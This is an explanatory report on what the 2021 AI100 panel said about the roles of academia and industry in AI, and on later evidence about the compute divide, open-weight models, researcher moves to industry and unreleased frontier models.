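# The 2021 AI100 report on academia and industry, and what followed

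## What the 2021 AI100 panel said about universities and companies

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a long-term assessment of AI and its effects on society, run from Stanford University. It began in the fall of 2014 and was modeled on a smaller exercise in 2008–2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought researchers together to discuss near-term developments, long-term possibilities and ethical concerns. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of experts and sets its questions. The first panel reported in September 2016 and the second in September 2021, so the third report is due in 2026.

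Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 2021 panel. Most of its 17 members held university posts; a few worked at Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) answers 14 questions, 12 of which the committee wrote as "standing questions" that later panels could revisit. Horvitz reasoned that at least two data points are needed to show a trend. The answers are expert judgment, supported mostly by other people's data. Standing question 8 (SQ8) concerned the proper roles of academia and industry in developing AI, deploying it and studying its impacts.

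Much of SQ8 is about the cost of training models. These models are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer runs examples through the function, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this a very large number of times. Language models in 2021 had billions of parameters and learned from billions of words, so training took an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers spread across graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Researchers call this processing power compute.

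### Money and publications

The panel started from the traditional division of labor, in which academics do basic research and teach while companies do applied research and build products. That division had eroded in AI. The panel attributed the resulting debate to companies outspending academia and government combined, and to many researchers leaving universities for full-time jobs in industry.

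In AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, the online text of SQ8, the panel wrote that US private enterprises "have spent" over $80 billion on AI, compared with an estimated $1.5 billion in federal non-defense research and development in 2020. The ratio is about 53 to 1, but it is a poor measure of the gap. The panel gave neither a period nor a source for the $80 billion. If the sum covered the five years since the first AI100 report, it would come to $16 billion a year and the ratio would drop to about 11 to 1. Private spending "on AI" may also include buying and installing the technology, whereas the federal figure covers only research and development. The panel also described the $1.5 billion differently in AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly*, where it called the same amount unclassified research, a category that can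 include defense work. Companies spent far more on any of these readings, but how much more is uncertain.

On publishing, the panel looked mainly at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Industrial researchers contributed 21 percent of its papers in 2020. Under a chart in the same answer, the panel wrote that "nearly a third" of NeurIPS papers include a Fortune Global 500 affiliation, meaning an author at one of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue. The second share is larger even though it covers fewer companies, probably because the two figures were counted differently.

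The 21 percent figure uses fractional counting, in which each of a paper's *n* authors receives 1/*n* of the credit, and an author with several affiliations splits that credit equally among them. The "nearly a third" figure counts whole papers. A paper by three university researchers and one Google employee adds a quarter of a paper to industry's total under fractional counting and a full paper under whole-paper counting, so joint work between companies and universities raises the whole-paper share much more. NeurIPS (2020) accepted 1,898 papers, so 21 percent amounts to about 400 papers' worth of credit, spread over a larger number of papers.

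The report is also inconsistent about the starting year. The panel compared the 21 percent with 9.5 percent in 2005, which it described as the time when submissions began to climb, but the footnote to that sentence refers to a comparison between 2020 and 2015. The conference's yearly figures, apparently for attendance, fit the footnote better, rising from 1,354 in 2010 to 2,581 in 2014 and 3,852 in 2015. The starting year matters for anyone extending the trend, because growth from 9.5 to 21 percent is about 17 percent a year over five years but only about 5 percent a year over fifteen.

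NeurIPS was also unusual, because companies had a larger presence at the top conferences than in the AI literature as a whole, which still came mostly from universities. The chart behind "nearly a third" came from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual statistical survey that grew out of AI100. In the same report, 89.6 percent of peer-reviewed US AI papers in 2019 had an academic affiliation and 19.2 percent a corporate one (a paper can have both). In China the academic share was 95.4 percent.

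The panel said the trend might make published research more applied, and perhaps leave researchers less free to study topics at odds with corporate interests, which could stifle long-term innovation. The trend might also speed the search for solutions to real-world problems.

### What the compute example covered

The panel cited one study to show how the mixing of academic and industrial research raised costs. Researchers had trained nearly 4,800 models, using the equivalent of 27 years of GPU time, at an estimated cost of $103,000 to $350,000. The panel wrote that such investments "are impossible for most academic researchers."

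The numbers come from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) and describe the development of a single model. NLP is natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The model, called LISA, identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. Its developers ran 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Most were presumably variations on the same design, since the project included 123 searches for better settings. Some jobs crashed within three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together they used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously for six months.

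Strubell and colleagues calculated the dollar range by multiplying the hours by Google's cloud prices, as if all the computing had been rented. The total is $103,000 at $0.43 an hour for capacity that Google may reclaim at any moment, and $350,000 at $1.46 an hour for guaranteed capacity. They estimated that the electricity cost $9,870 and that comparable hardware would cost about $145,000 to buy, though it could be reused for the next project. Training LISA once would have cost between $52 and $175 in the cloud, so nearly all the expense came from trial and error.

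*Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (Strubell, Verga and colleagues, 2018), which presented LISA, has five authors. Three, including the lead author, were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and two were at Google AI Language. Neither the LISA paper nor the cost study makes clear who owned the GPUs, so Google may have contributed computing as well as ideas. Still, academics led the project that the panel used as an example of spending most academics can't afford. This doesn't contradict the panel's claim, which is only about "most" academics, but the example is better evidence of inequality among universities than of a divide between universities and companies.

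Other figures in the cost study would have supported the panel's point more directly. An industry team's automated search for a better translation model would have cost between $943,000 and $3.2 million on rented GPUs, or between $44,000 and $147,000 on Google's specialized chips. Companies and other organizations outside academia had developed most of the models in the study. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2020), the shorter version that the panel cited, called the full development cycle "prohibitively expensive." By then Strubell was affiliated with Facebook AI Research. The panel added in a footnote that newer models were far larger. GPT-3, from the company OpenAI, had about 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest language model in the cost study.

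A few paragraphs earlier, the panel had written that turning basic AI research into products was easier than ever, thanks to fairly cheap cloud computing, open-source software and pre-trained models. It gave the example of Duolingo, a language-learning company that academics at Carnegie Mellon built and that went public in 2021 at a valuation of $5 billion. The two remarks are compatible because a researcher who adapts an existing model pays for a few training runs, while one who develops a new model pays for thousands. On this account, cheap computing helps academics start companies much more than it helps them compete in building the underlying models.

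### Sharing, training and oversight

To ease the imbalance, the panel first suggested creating ways to share models and the environments for evaluating them. Its example was OpenAI, which released the parameters of its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and provided access to GPT-3 in 2020. The panel grouped these together, but anyone with a model's parameters can run it, alter it and examine its internal workings, while access through a company's servers lets a researcher send inputs and read outputs for as long as the company permits it. The panel also pointed to a 2021 recommendation by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for federal data repositories and access to large-scale computing, but left open how best to allocate such resources.

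The panel thought companies had good reason to act on privacy and fairness because they want satisfied customers, but it doubted that this was the same as wanting to get the answer right. It also thought closer ties between universities and companies might draw attention away from long-term problems and from problems that conflict with commercial interests. Students could face ownership disputes if a company holds some of the rights to their supervisor's work.

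The panel saw a staffing problem in education, with student demand growing while faculty were leaving, but no sustained dip in computer science doctorates yet. As a partial solution, it suggested that industry play a larger role in training, through internships and company-led courses. This would fill gaps in the curriculum but also deepen the entanglement between universities and companies that worried the panel elsewhere in the same answer.

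The last part of SQ8 dealt with oversight. After a dispute at Google over ethics research, many in the field doubted that companies could monitor themselves, and the panel observed that a company can easily withdraw support from an ethics group whose findings conflict with its near-term business. It added that outsiders can study filter bubbles or polarization most easily when a collaboration gives them access to data and platforms. These points imply that independent researchers depend on the goodwill of the companies they study. As a remedy, the panel suggested that government regulation "may" be required, and said governments should consult researchers before changing the rules.

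### Earlier evidence of a compute divide

Earlier papers had already raised this worry. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, examined five years of papers at three main conferences for signs of industry influence. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, coined the term "compute divide" for unequal access to computing power. The AI Index (2021) drew on their work for its section on corporate papers and repeated the term. The panel reprinted a chart from the AI Index but did not use the term. Ahmed and Wahed's data end in 2019, so the "nearly a third" figure is probably a year older than the 21 percent beside it.

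Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences and 47 covered other fields, such as software engineering. They used the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest as their turning point. A neural network trained on GPUs won by a margin that surprised the field, and the win made deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, suddenly popular. Because few researchers expected this, Ahmed and Wahed treated it as a natural experiment.

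The difficulty is to know what would have happened at AI conferences without that surprise. Ahmed and Wahed used the non-AI conferences to estimate shared trends over time, measured how closely each AI conference had followed them before 2012, and projected the result forward. The effect in any year is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is the number of papers a group actually published at a conference and *Y*(0) is the projected number. They then averaged this over the AI conferences and the years from 2012. They ran the analysis with both methods of counting:

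| Group | Whole papers, change per conference per year | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

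Fractional counting roughly halves the large technology firms' gain, because most of the growth came from joint papers. Papers by firms alone rose by about 8 per conference per year, while papers by firms and universities together, mainly top-50 universities, rose by about 41. The strongest universities gained along with the companies, and lower-ranked institutions lost. The LISA project, whose authors were at a university and at Google, is an example of this kind of partnership.

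Ahmed and Wahed have good evidence that the rise of deep learning changed who published, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with software engineering conferences in place of AI ones, or with a false starting date of 2009. These checks don't isolate compute as the cause, because large firms also had private datasets and the money to hire scarce specialists, as Ahmed and Wahed wrote. Their evidence on compute is a correlation with a yearly estimate of the computing used by the best-known models, and an analysis of abstracts in which large firms and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often than lower-ranked universities did. They also conceded that their estimates of the later effects for firms may be too high, since companies drawn to AI may have published less in the comparison fields.

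### The claims to check

Compute had a modest place in the panel's thinking, and the panel's one-paragraph summary of SQ8 did not mention it. Answering another standing question, whether engineers should build human knowledge into AI systems, AI100 panelists wrote that general-purpose methods were running into limits, including available computation, and that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end." Anyone who accepted that in 2021 had some reason to expect the advantage of large computing budgets to shrink.

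SQ8 contains seven claims that later evidence can test. The panel attached no deadlines or thresholds to them.

| Subject | The panel's claim | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies outspend academia and government combined | Description | Private and public spending for the same year, on the same definition |
| Model building | Most academics cannot afford to develop large models | Description | Who builds the most capable models, and at what cost |
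| Model sharing | Ways to share models and evaluation environments would ease the imbalance | Remedy | Which models outsiders can download, and which they can only query |
| Researchers | Many are leaving academia for full-time industry jobs | Description | Moves by faculty, and the first jobs of new PhDs |
| Research agenda | Research may become more applied and avoid topics that run counter to commercial interests | Worry | What companies publish, and what they stop publishing |
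| Scrutiny | Companies can drop ethics work that conflicts with their business | Worry | Outside access to models and data, and legal duties to provide it |
| Public compute | Federal data repositories and large-scale computing for researchers | Remedy | Capacity delivered, and who receives it |

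## Who has built the leading AI models since 2021

The 2021 panel supported its claim about the cost of model building with a single project. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between academia and industry across the field, using a dataset of 650 notable machine-learning models that Sevilla and colleagues had compiled in 2022. A model qualified as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance, or was among the most cited tenth of AI publications from its period. The paper classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter of models from around the same time. A fixed threshold would soon have gone out of date, because training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

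University labs built around 65 percent of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers have built most of them since 2017, and about 81 percent in 2022. The 2022 figure covers few models. Later counts put that year's notable models at 91, so the top quarter would be roughly two dozen, and reclassifying one model would move the share by about four points. A few borderline cases could not explain the fall from 65 to 10 percent, however. In a simpler count of 23 new models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

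ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model trained on protein sequences, was the largest academic exception among self-supervised models, an important class that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data and needs no human labels. An academically led team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and still used less than 1 percent of the compute behind the largest industry model. Age may explain part of this more than hundredfold gap, but at the usual rate of growth, a company model two years newer would have had only 16 times the compute.

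The gap between industry and academia was smaller in ordinary research projects. Besiroglu and colleagues also recorded the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30 percent of them had better equipment than the best academic setups. Many of the rest had equipment similar to that of academics. These figures cover the chips' peak speed but not how long each team ran them, so they don't measure total compute.

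Money explains only part of the divide. Besiroglu and colleagues also pointed to a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters and to companies' easier access to data centers. They added that academics study a wider range of topics, many of which need little compute, so some of the difference reflects what academics choose to work on. The divide may be narrower in China. Chinese research organizations, some with strong government support, built a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry.

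In a 2023 *Science* article, *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compared models by their number of parameters. In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The 96 percent figure is higher than the 81 percent above, probably because the two groups of researchers defined "large" differently. They may also have treated joint projects differently. Parameter count is also a rougher guide to cost than compute is, since the same model costs more to train on more data.

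### Industry's share in 2025

By 2025, companies dominated even when models of all sizes were counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the annual survey, lists 95 notable models for the year. Companies alone built 87 of them, or 91.6 percent. Companies and universities built five together, universities alone built one, and other organizations built two. Tsinghua University appears on four of the 95, so at least three of those must have been joint projects.

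The 81 percent in 2022 covers only large models, while the later figure covers all notable models, so the ten-point difference between them does not show a rise. The two counts are also not independent, because both draw on the model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, whose staff select the models by hand.

Investment has also grown. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stark Insider (2026), although Chinese state-guided funds make the Chinese figure hard to interpret. These figures count money that investors put into AI companies, which may spend it on sales as well as research. They exclude what a company like Google spends from its own revenue. The US figure is therefore consistent with the 2021 panel's claim about spending but isn't enough to confirm it.

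Stanford HAI also estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. Companies use this capacity both to train models and to run them for customers, so the 3.3-fold figure does not measure growth in compute per model.

Outsiders know less and less about how companies use those chips. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020, the numbers of models with unreleased code and with open-source code had been about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most compute-intensive models. Fudan University noted in a commentary on the survey that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index,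 which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Quartz pointed out that Google and OpenAI support the AI Index and that employees of AI companies wrote parts of it. There is little sign that this support softened the findings on disclosure, which are unflattering to both companies.

This secrecy also makes the compute divide harder to measure. Training a language model of the usual design takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If a company withholds both numbers, Epoch AI can estimate compute from the hardware and how heavily the company used it. Failing that, it can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. But an estimate based on scores can't serve as evidence that more compute produced better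 scores. Compute estimates are therefore least reliable for the leading models, where the divide is widest.

### Why the frontier is more concentrated

The share of notable models understates concentration among the most capable ones because it gives every notable model equal weight. A highly cited specialized system counts as much as the best general-purpose model.

According to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the best models in October 2026. The same three companies led in December. In the 2025 count of notable models, OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Anthropic 7, for a combined 38 of 95, or 40 percent. Alibaba had 11, more than Anthropic.

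How far the three are ahead depends on the measure. Quartz put the lead of Anthropic's top model over the best Chinese model at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. The underlying ratings from Stanford HAI are 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On this kind of scale, a model rated *d* points higher should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, which is about 56 percent when *d* = 39. The difference could be larger on long or difficult work, because voters on such a site ask many questions that both models answer well. The closest Chinese competitors are mostly companies too, so a wider definition of the frontier would add more firms and hardly any universities.

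### Models that anyone can download

The strongest counter-evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The 2021 panel had hoped that sharing models would ease the imbalance, and companies have since shared some very capable ones. Ma and Yang wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* that every few months a leading US laboratory releases a frontier model and a Chinese open-weight model soon comes close to it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 was one of the strongest Chinese models in late 2026.

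Western companies also release such models. The French company Mistral published the parameters of its Large 4 model in late October, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI (2026) in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

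A university researcher can now alter and take apart models far beyond anything available in 2021, but may not have the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 25 of them. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts the number to seven, usually at some loss of quality. Some university groups have that much hardware, but many don't.

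Smaller models are easier to use. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has 32 billion parameters and fits on one H100. Stanford HAI found that it matches Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute achieved this mainly by carefully choosing and cleaning its training data. This is the best evidence that an organization outside industry can still build a competitive model, although matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks doesn't mean matching it overall. The institute also publishes its data and training code, which is closer to the sharing the panel had in mind than publishing parameters alone.

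Most of the strongest open-weight models still come from companies, which decide whether to release the next one. Besiroglu and colleagues listed commercial reasons for a company to publish its models: outsiders find faults and make improvements at no charge, new employees already know the technology, and the company can sell related products. A company that expects to earn more by keeping its methods from competitors has a reason to stop publishing them. Already in 2025, the most common way to release a notable model was through an application programming interface (API), the kind of access OpenAI gave to GPT-3, which developers used for 45 of the 95 models. Open-weight models thus reduce the imbalance in who can study and adapt AI much more than the imbalance in who can build it.

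### Cheaper to run, more expensive to lead

Falling prices seem to point the other way. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. PyTorchKR gave a drop of about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 12.7-fold a year. The cost of some abilities has fallen even faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A researcher with $10,000 could have bought about 33,000 answers at the first price and 25 million at the second.

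These are the costs of running an existing model. The panel worried about the cost of developing one, which has risen at the frontier. Suppose that the compute for a leading training run keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate Besiroglu and colleagues cited for earlier models, and that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law. The cost of a frontier run would then grow by a factor of 4/√2, or about 2.8, each year. The table assumes a task that initially costs $1 to run, a training run that initially costs $100 million, and a fixed research grant of $1 million. All three figures are invented.

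| Years later | Running the same task at the same quality | Training a new frontier model | Share of that training run a $1 million grant would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $100 million | 1% |
| 1 | 7.7 cents | $283 million | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.6 cents | $800 million | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.05 cents | $2.3 billion | 0.04% |

After three years, the grant buys over 2,000 times as many answers of the original quality, but the share of the leading training run it covers has fallen to one twenty-third of what it was. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If the price of computing halved every year, the cost of the leading training run would still double annually. A fixed budget covers a smaller and smaller share of that cost as long as companies increase their compute faster than its price falls.

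A company can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. Running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations per token, and training it on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND*. If a company halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text, each answer costs half as much to produce, but training costs twice as much. The smaller model can be just as good because it has learned from more data.

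Training a model of fixed ability becomes cheaper over time, as better data and methods reduce the compute it needs. A university may eventually be able to train a model as good as an old frontier model. That would help it study how such models work, but wouldn't give it a part in building the current ones.

### Models that companies keep back

Published comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, but companies also have stronger ones. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system from an organization called PSI had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by its third day. In the AI Index, "unreleased" describes models that only the developer or selected partners can use. Researchers without access to such models may therefore be further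 behind than public rankings suggest.

Anthropic has since made the gap company policy. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. This rule implies that Anthropic's researchers will keep working with models that the public can't use.

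The pause complicates the 2021 panel's remedy of sharing models, because a model that helps researchers may also help people who want to do harm. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Holding a model back may be safer, but it leaves universities more dependent on whatever access the company grants.

### The 2026 AI100 report

The third AI100 panel reached a similar view of the frontier in its report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, which came out on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, chaired the 12-person panel (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The fifth of the panel's 12 main takeaways is that frontier development "is concentrated among a small number of U.S. and Chinese actors," which raises international concerns about who will own the leading technologies and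 have access to them (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

The 2021 panel contrasted universities with companies, using mostly American examples. None of the 12 takeaways from 2026 is about universities. The concern about access now extends to whole countries, most of which have no frontier developer. Another takeaway is that the public has had little say in how AI is developed.

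The two panels also differ on compute. The 2021 panelists doubted that deep learning would stay dominant, whereas the 2026 panel credited the main advances in generative AI over the following five years to scaling, or building models with ever more compute and data. But it, too, expects limits. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that good new data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much, so progress will depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

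Smaller models would help universities, as OLMo has shown, but longer reasoning might not, because it uses more compute on every question. A laboratory that can run thousands of long reasoning attempts at once would keep its advantage even if training runs stopped growing.

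## Researchers, basic research and outside scrutiny since 2021

Besides access to models, the 2021 panel worried that universities were losing the people who teach and do long-term research, that commercial interests would narrow what the field studies, and that companies would end up checking their own work.

### Professors who left for industry

Citing a 2020 draft by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, the AI100 panel reported that 131 AI faculty left for industry between 2004 and 2018 and another 90 took reduced academic roles. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin revised the count to 141 full departures and 70 partial ones, all from North American universities. Of these 211 professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded AI startups.

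Gofman and Jin searched for LinkedIn profiles by keyword and by the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three AI conferences. They removed people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post and checked the remaining 4,086 profiles for company jobs. In tests at four universities, the method found an average of 71 percent of AI professors, so the true number of departures may be closer to 300, unless professors who leave are more likely than others to have a LinkedIn profile. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018.

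The panel wrote that the study had found harm to PhD training, but the 2022 version measures how many graduates go on to found AI startups. Its basic equation is

ln(1 + *E*) = *u* + *t* + *βB* + *φR* + error

where *E* is the number of founders among a university's graduates in a given year, *B* is the average share of its AI professors who left in the preceding years, and *R* is its computer science ranking. The terms *u* and *t* absorb lasting differences between universities and changes that affect all of them in the same year. A negative *β* means that a university produces fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

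When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation rose by one standard deviation, the number of founders fell by nearly 5 percent and their early funding by 20 percent. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin suggest that students who enroll after a professor has left miss that professor's teaching entirely, while those already enrolled have learned something. Other information technology startups from the same universities showed no such decline, so a general problem at those universities is an unlikely cause.

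This indirectly supports the panel's concern about teaching. The effect was stronger among founders with a master's degree or PhD, but Gofman and Jin did not count doctorates. They found no evidence that departures made a university less attractive to PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed a much larger group, linking the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. Industry employed 48 percent of them in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Higher pay in industry probably contributed. By 2021, being in the top 1 percent of earners took about $1.9 million a year in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. After 2017, researchers under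 40 moved more often to large, long-established firms, but no more often to other employers.

These exit rates cover more than professors. Akcigit and colleagues counted people as researchers from their first paper onward, so a PhD student with a university salary and one publication could count as a departure after taking a company job. A growing number of PhD students could therefore raise the exit rate even if every professor stayed.

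### Where new PhDs go

The panel reported a fear that faculty departures would reduce the number of computer science doctorates. For AI, the opposite has happened so far. Stanford HAI published these figures for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, based on the Computing Research Association's annual survey:

| Year | Academia | Industry | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
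| 2021 | 84 | 195 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 79 | 280 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 103 | 278 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 145 | 288 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

The total rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went into academia, eight into industry and six into government. The number entering academia stayed between 42 and 84 from 2010 to 2022, then reached 145 in 2024. The table omits graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to 63 percent.

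Stanford HAI concluded that these figures challenge the idea of a brain drain. They do for people starting their careers, but they exclude professors who leave later. Industry's share is also about the same as in 2017. Its hiring of new AI PhDs barely changed after 2022, so some graduates may have chosen academia because companies had fewer openings for them. The figures also don't separate permanent academic posts from temporary ones. Since a doctorate usually takes five years or more, most of the 2024 graduates enrolled before the panel reported. If more recent departures have damaged PhD training, the effect may not be visible yet.

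More doctorates may not solve the staffing problem the panel described. *AI Faculty Shortages*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, found mounting evidence that US computer science departments had too few faculty to meet demand for AI teaching. However, departments in the United States and Canada projected that their computing faculty would grow from 6,683 in 2024–25 to 7,501 in 2026–27, according to Stanford HAI, though these figures cover all of computing and not just AI.

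Researchers can also move between countries without leaving academia. Stanford HAI reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, including 80 percent in the last year alone, so arrivals had already dropped by almost half before that year. Nonresidents earned 55 percent of US doctorates in AI software-related fields in 2024, so a decline in students coming from abroad could reduce the number of new PhDs even if no professor leaves for a company.

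### What companies and universities study

Others shared the panel's concern about commercial influence on research. Karen Levy, a member of the panel, and Fernando Delgado noted in *A Community-Centered Research Agenda for AI Innovation Policy* that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had criticized the commercial agenda behind machine-learning research.

One way to look for this influence is to compare what companies and universities publish. In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021) examined 14,686 papers from five leading conferences between 2010 and 2019. They sorted the titles and abstracts into 20 topics, such as face recognition and object tracking, using software that groups words that often occur together. The popularity of these topics changed in similar ways in industry and academia.

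That result is only mildly reassuring, since topics could match either because companies have little influence or because academics have adopted the companies' priorities. The categories are also so broad that a paper on making face recognition more accurate and one on its dangers could both fall under face recognition. Company researchers alone wrote only 548 of the papers, so Kotseruba and colleagues had to rely on joint papers with academics to represent industry, which makes the two groups look more alike.

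They found a larger difference in citations. Papers by company researchers alone averaged 23 citations from other papers in the dataset, compared with 11 for joint papers and 10 for academic ones. A few famous papers may account for much of this gap, since two of the ten most cited came from industry alone. Academics alone still wrote 67 of the decade's 100 most influential papers, by a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers.

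Newer studies follow individual researchers before and after they change jobs. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to join industry, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterward. This doesn't contradict the computer-vision result, because a company can publish highly cited papers while the people it hires become less influential. Part of the decline may have happened even without the move to industry, if companies hire people at the peak of their success.

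Akcigit and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing researchers who moved to industry with others who moved between academic jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65 percent fewer papers and obtained 530 percent more patents, relative to the comparison group. This is good evidence that companies direct researchers toward work that they can own. It is weaker evidence that the research became more applied, because a company can also keep basic research secret. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, before the boom in generative AI.

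Computing costs may also shape what academics study. Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million papers on 25 machine-learning topics. When compute-related terms in a topic's abstracts increased by 10 percent, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73 percent overall and by 2.43 percent in natural-language processing. This may be because academics avoid expensive topics, but it could also be because companies prefer topics where large-scale computing is worthwhile.

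### Basic research with unreleased models

Pure mathematics has become a counterexample to the panel's expectation that more industry involvement would make research more applied. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from a model that the company had not yet released. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

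Mathematicians can check these results without the model. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 percent of the October papers came with proofs that a computer can verify. Lean is a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment by giving the same model the same problems, nor can they vary the prompts or find out how the problems it solved differ from those it failed on.

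OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions in the August results would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of one of its public models. Many university departments could pay that, but none could buy access to the model that found them.

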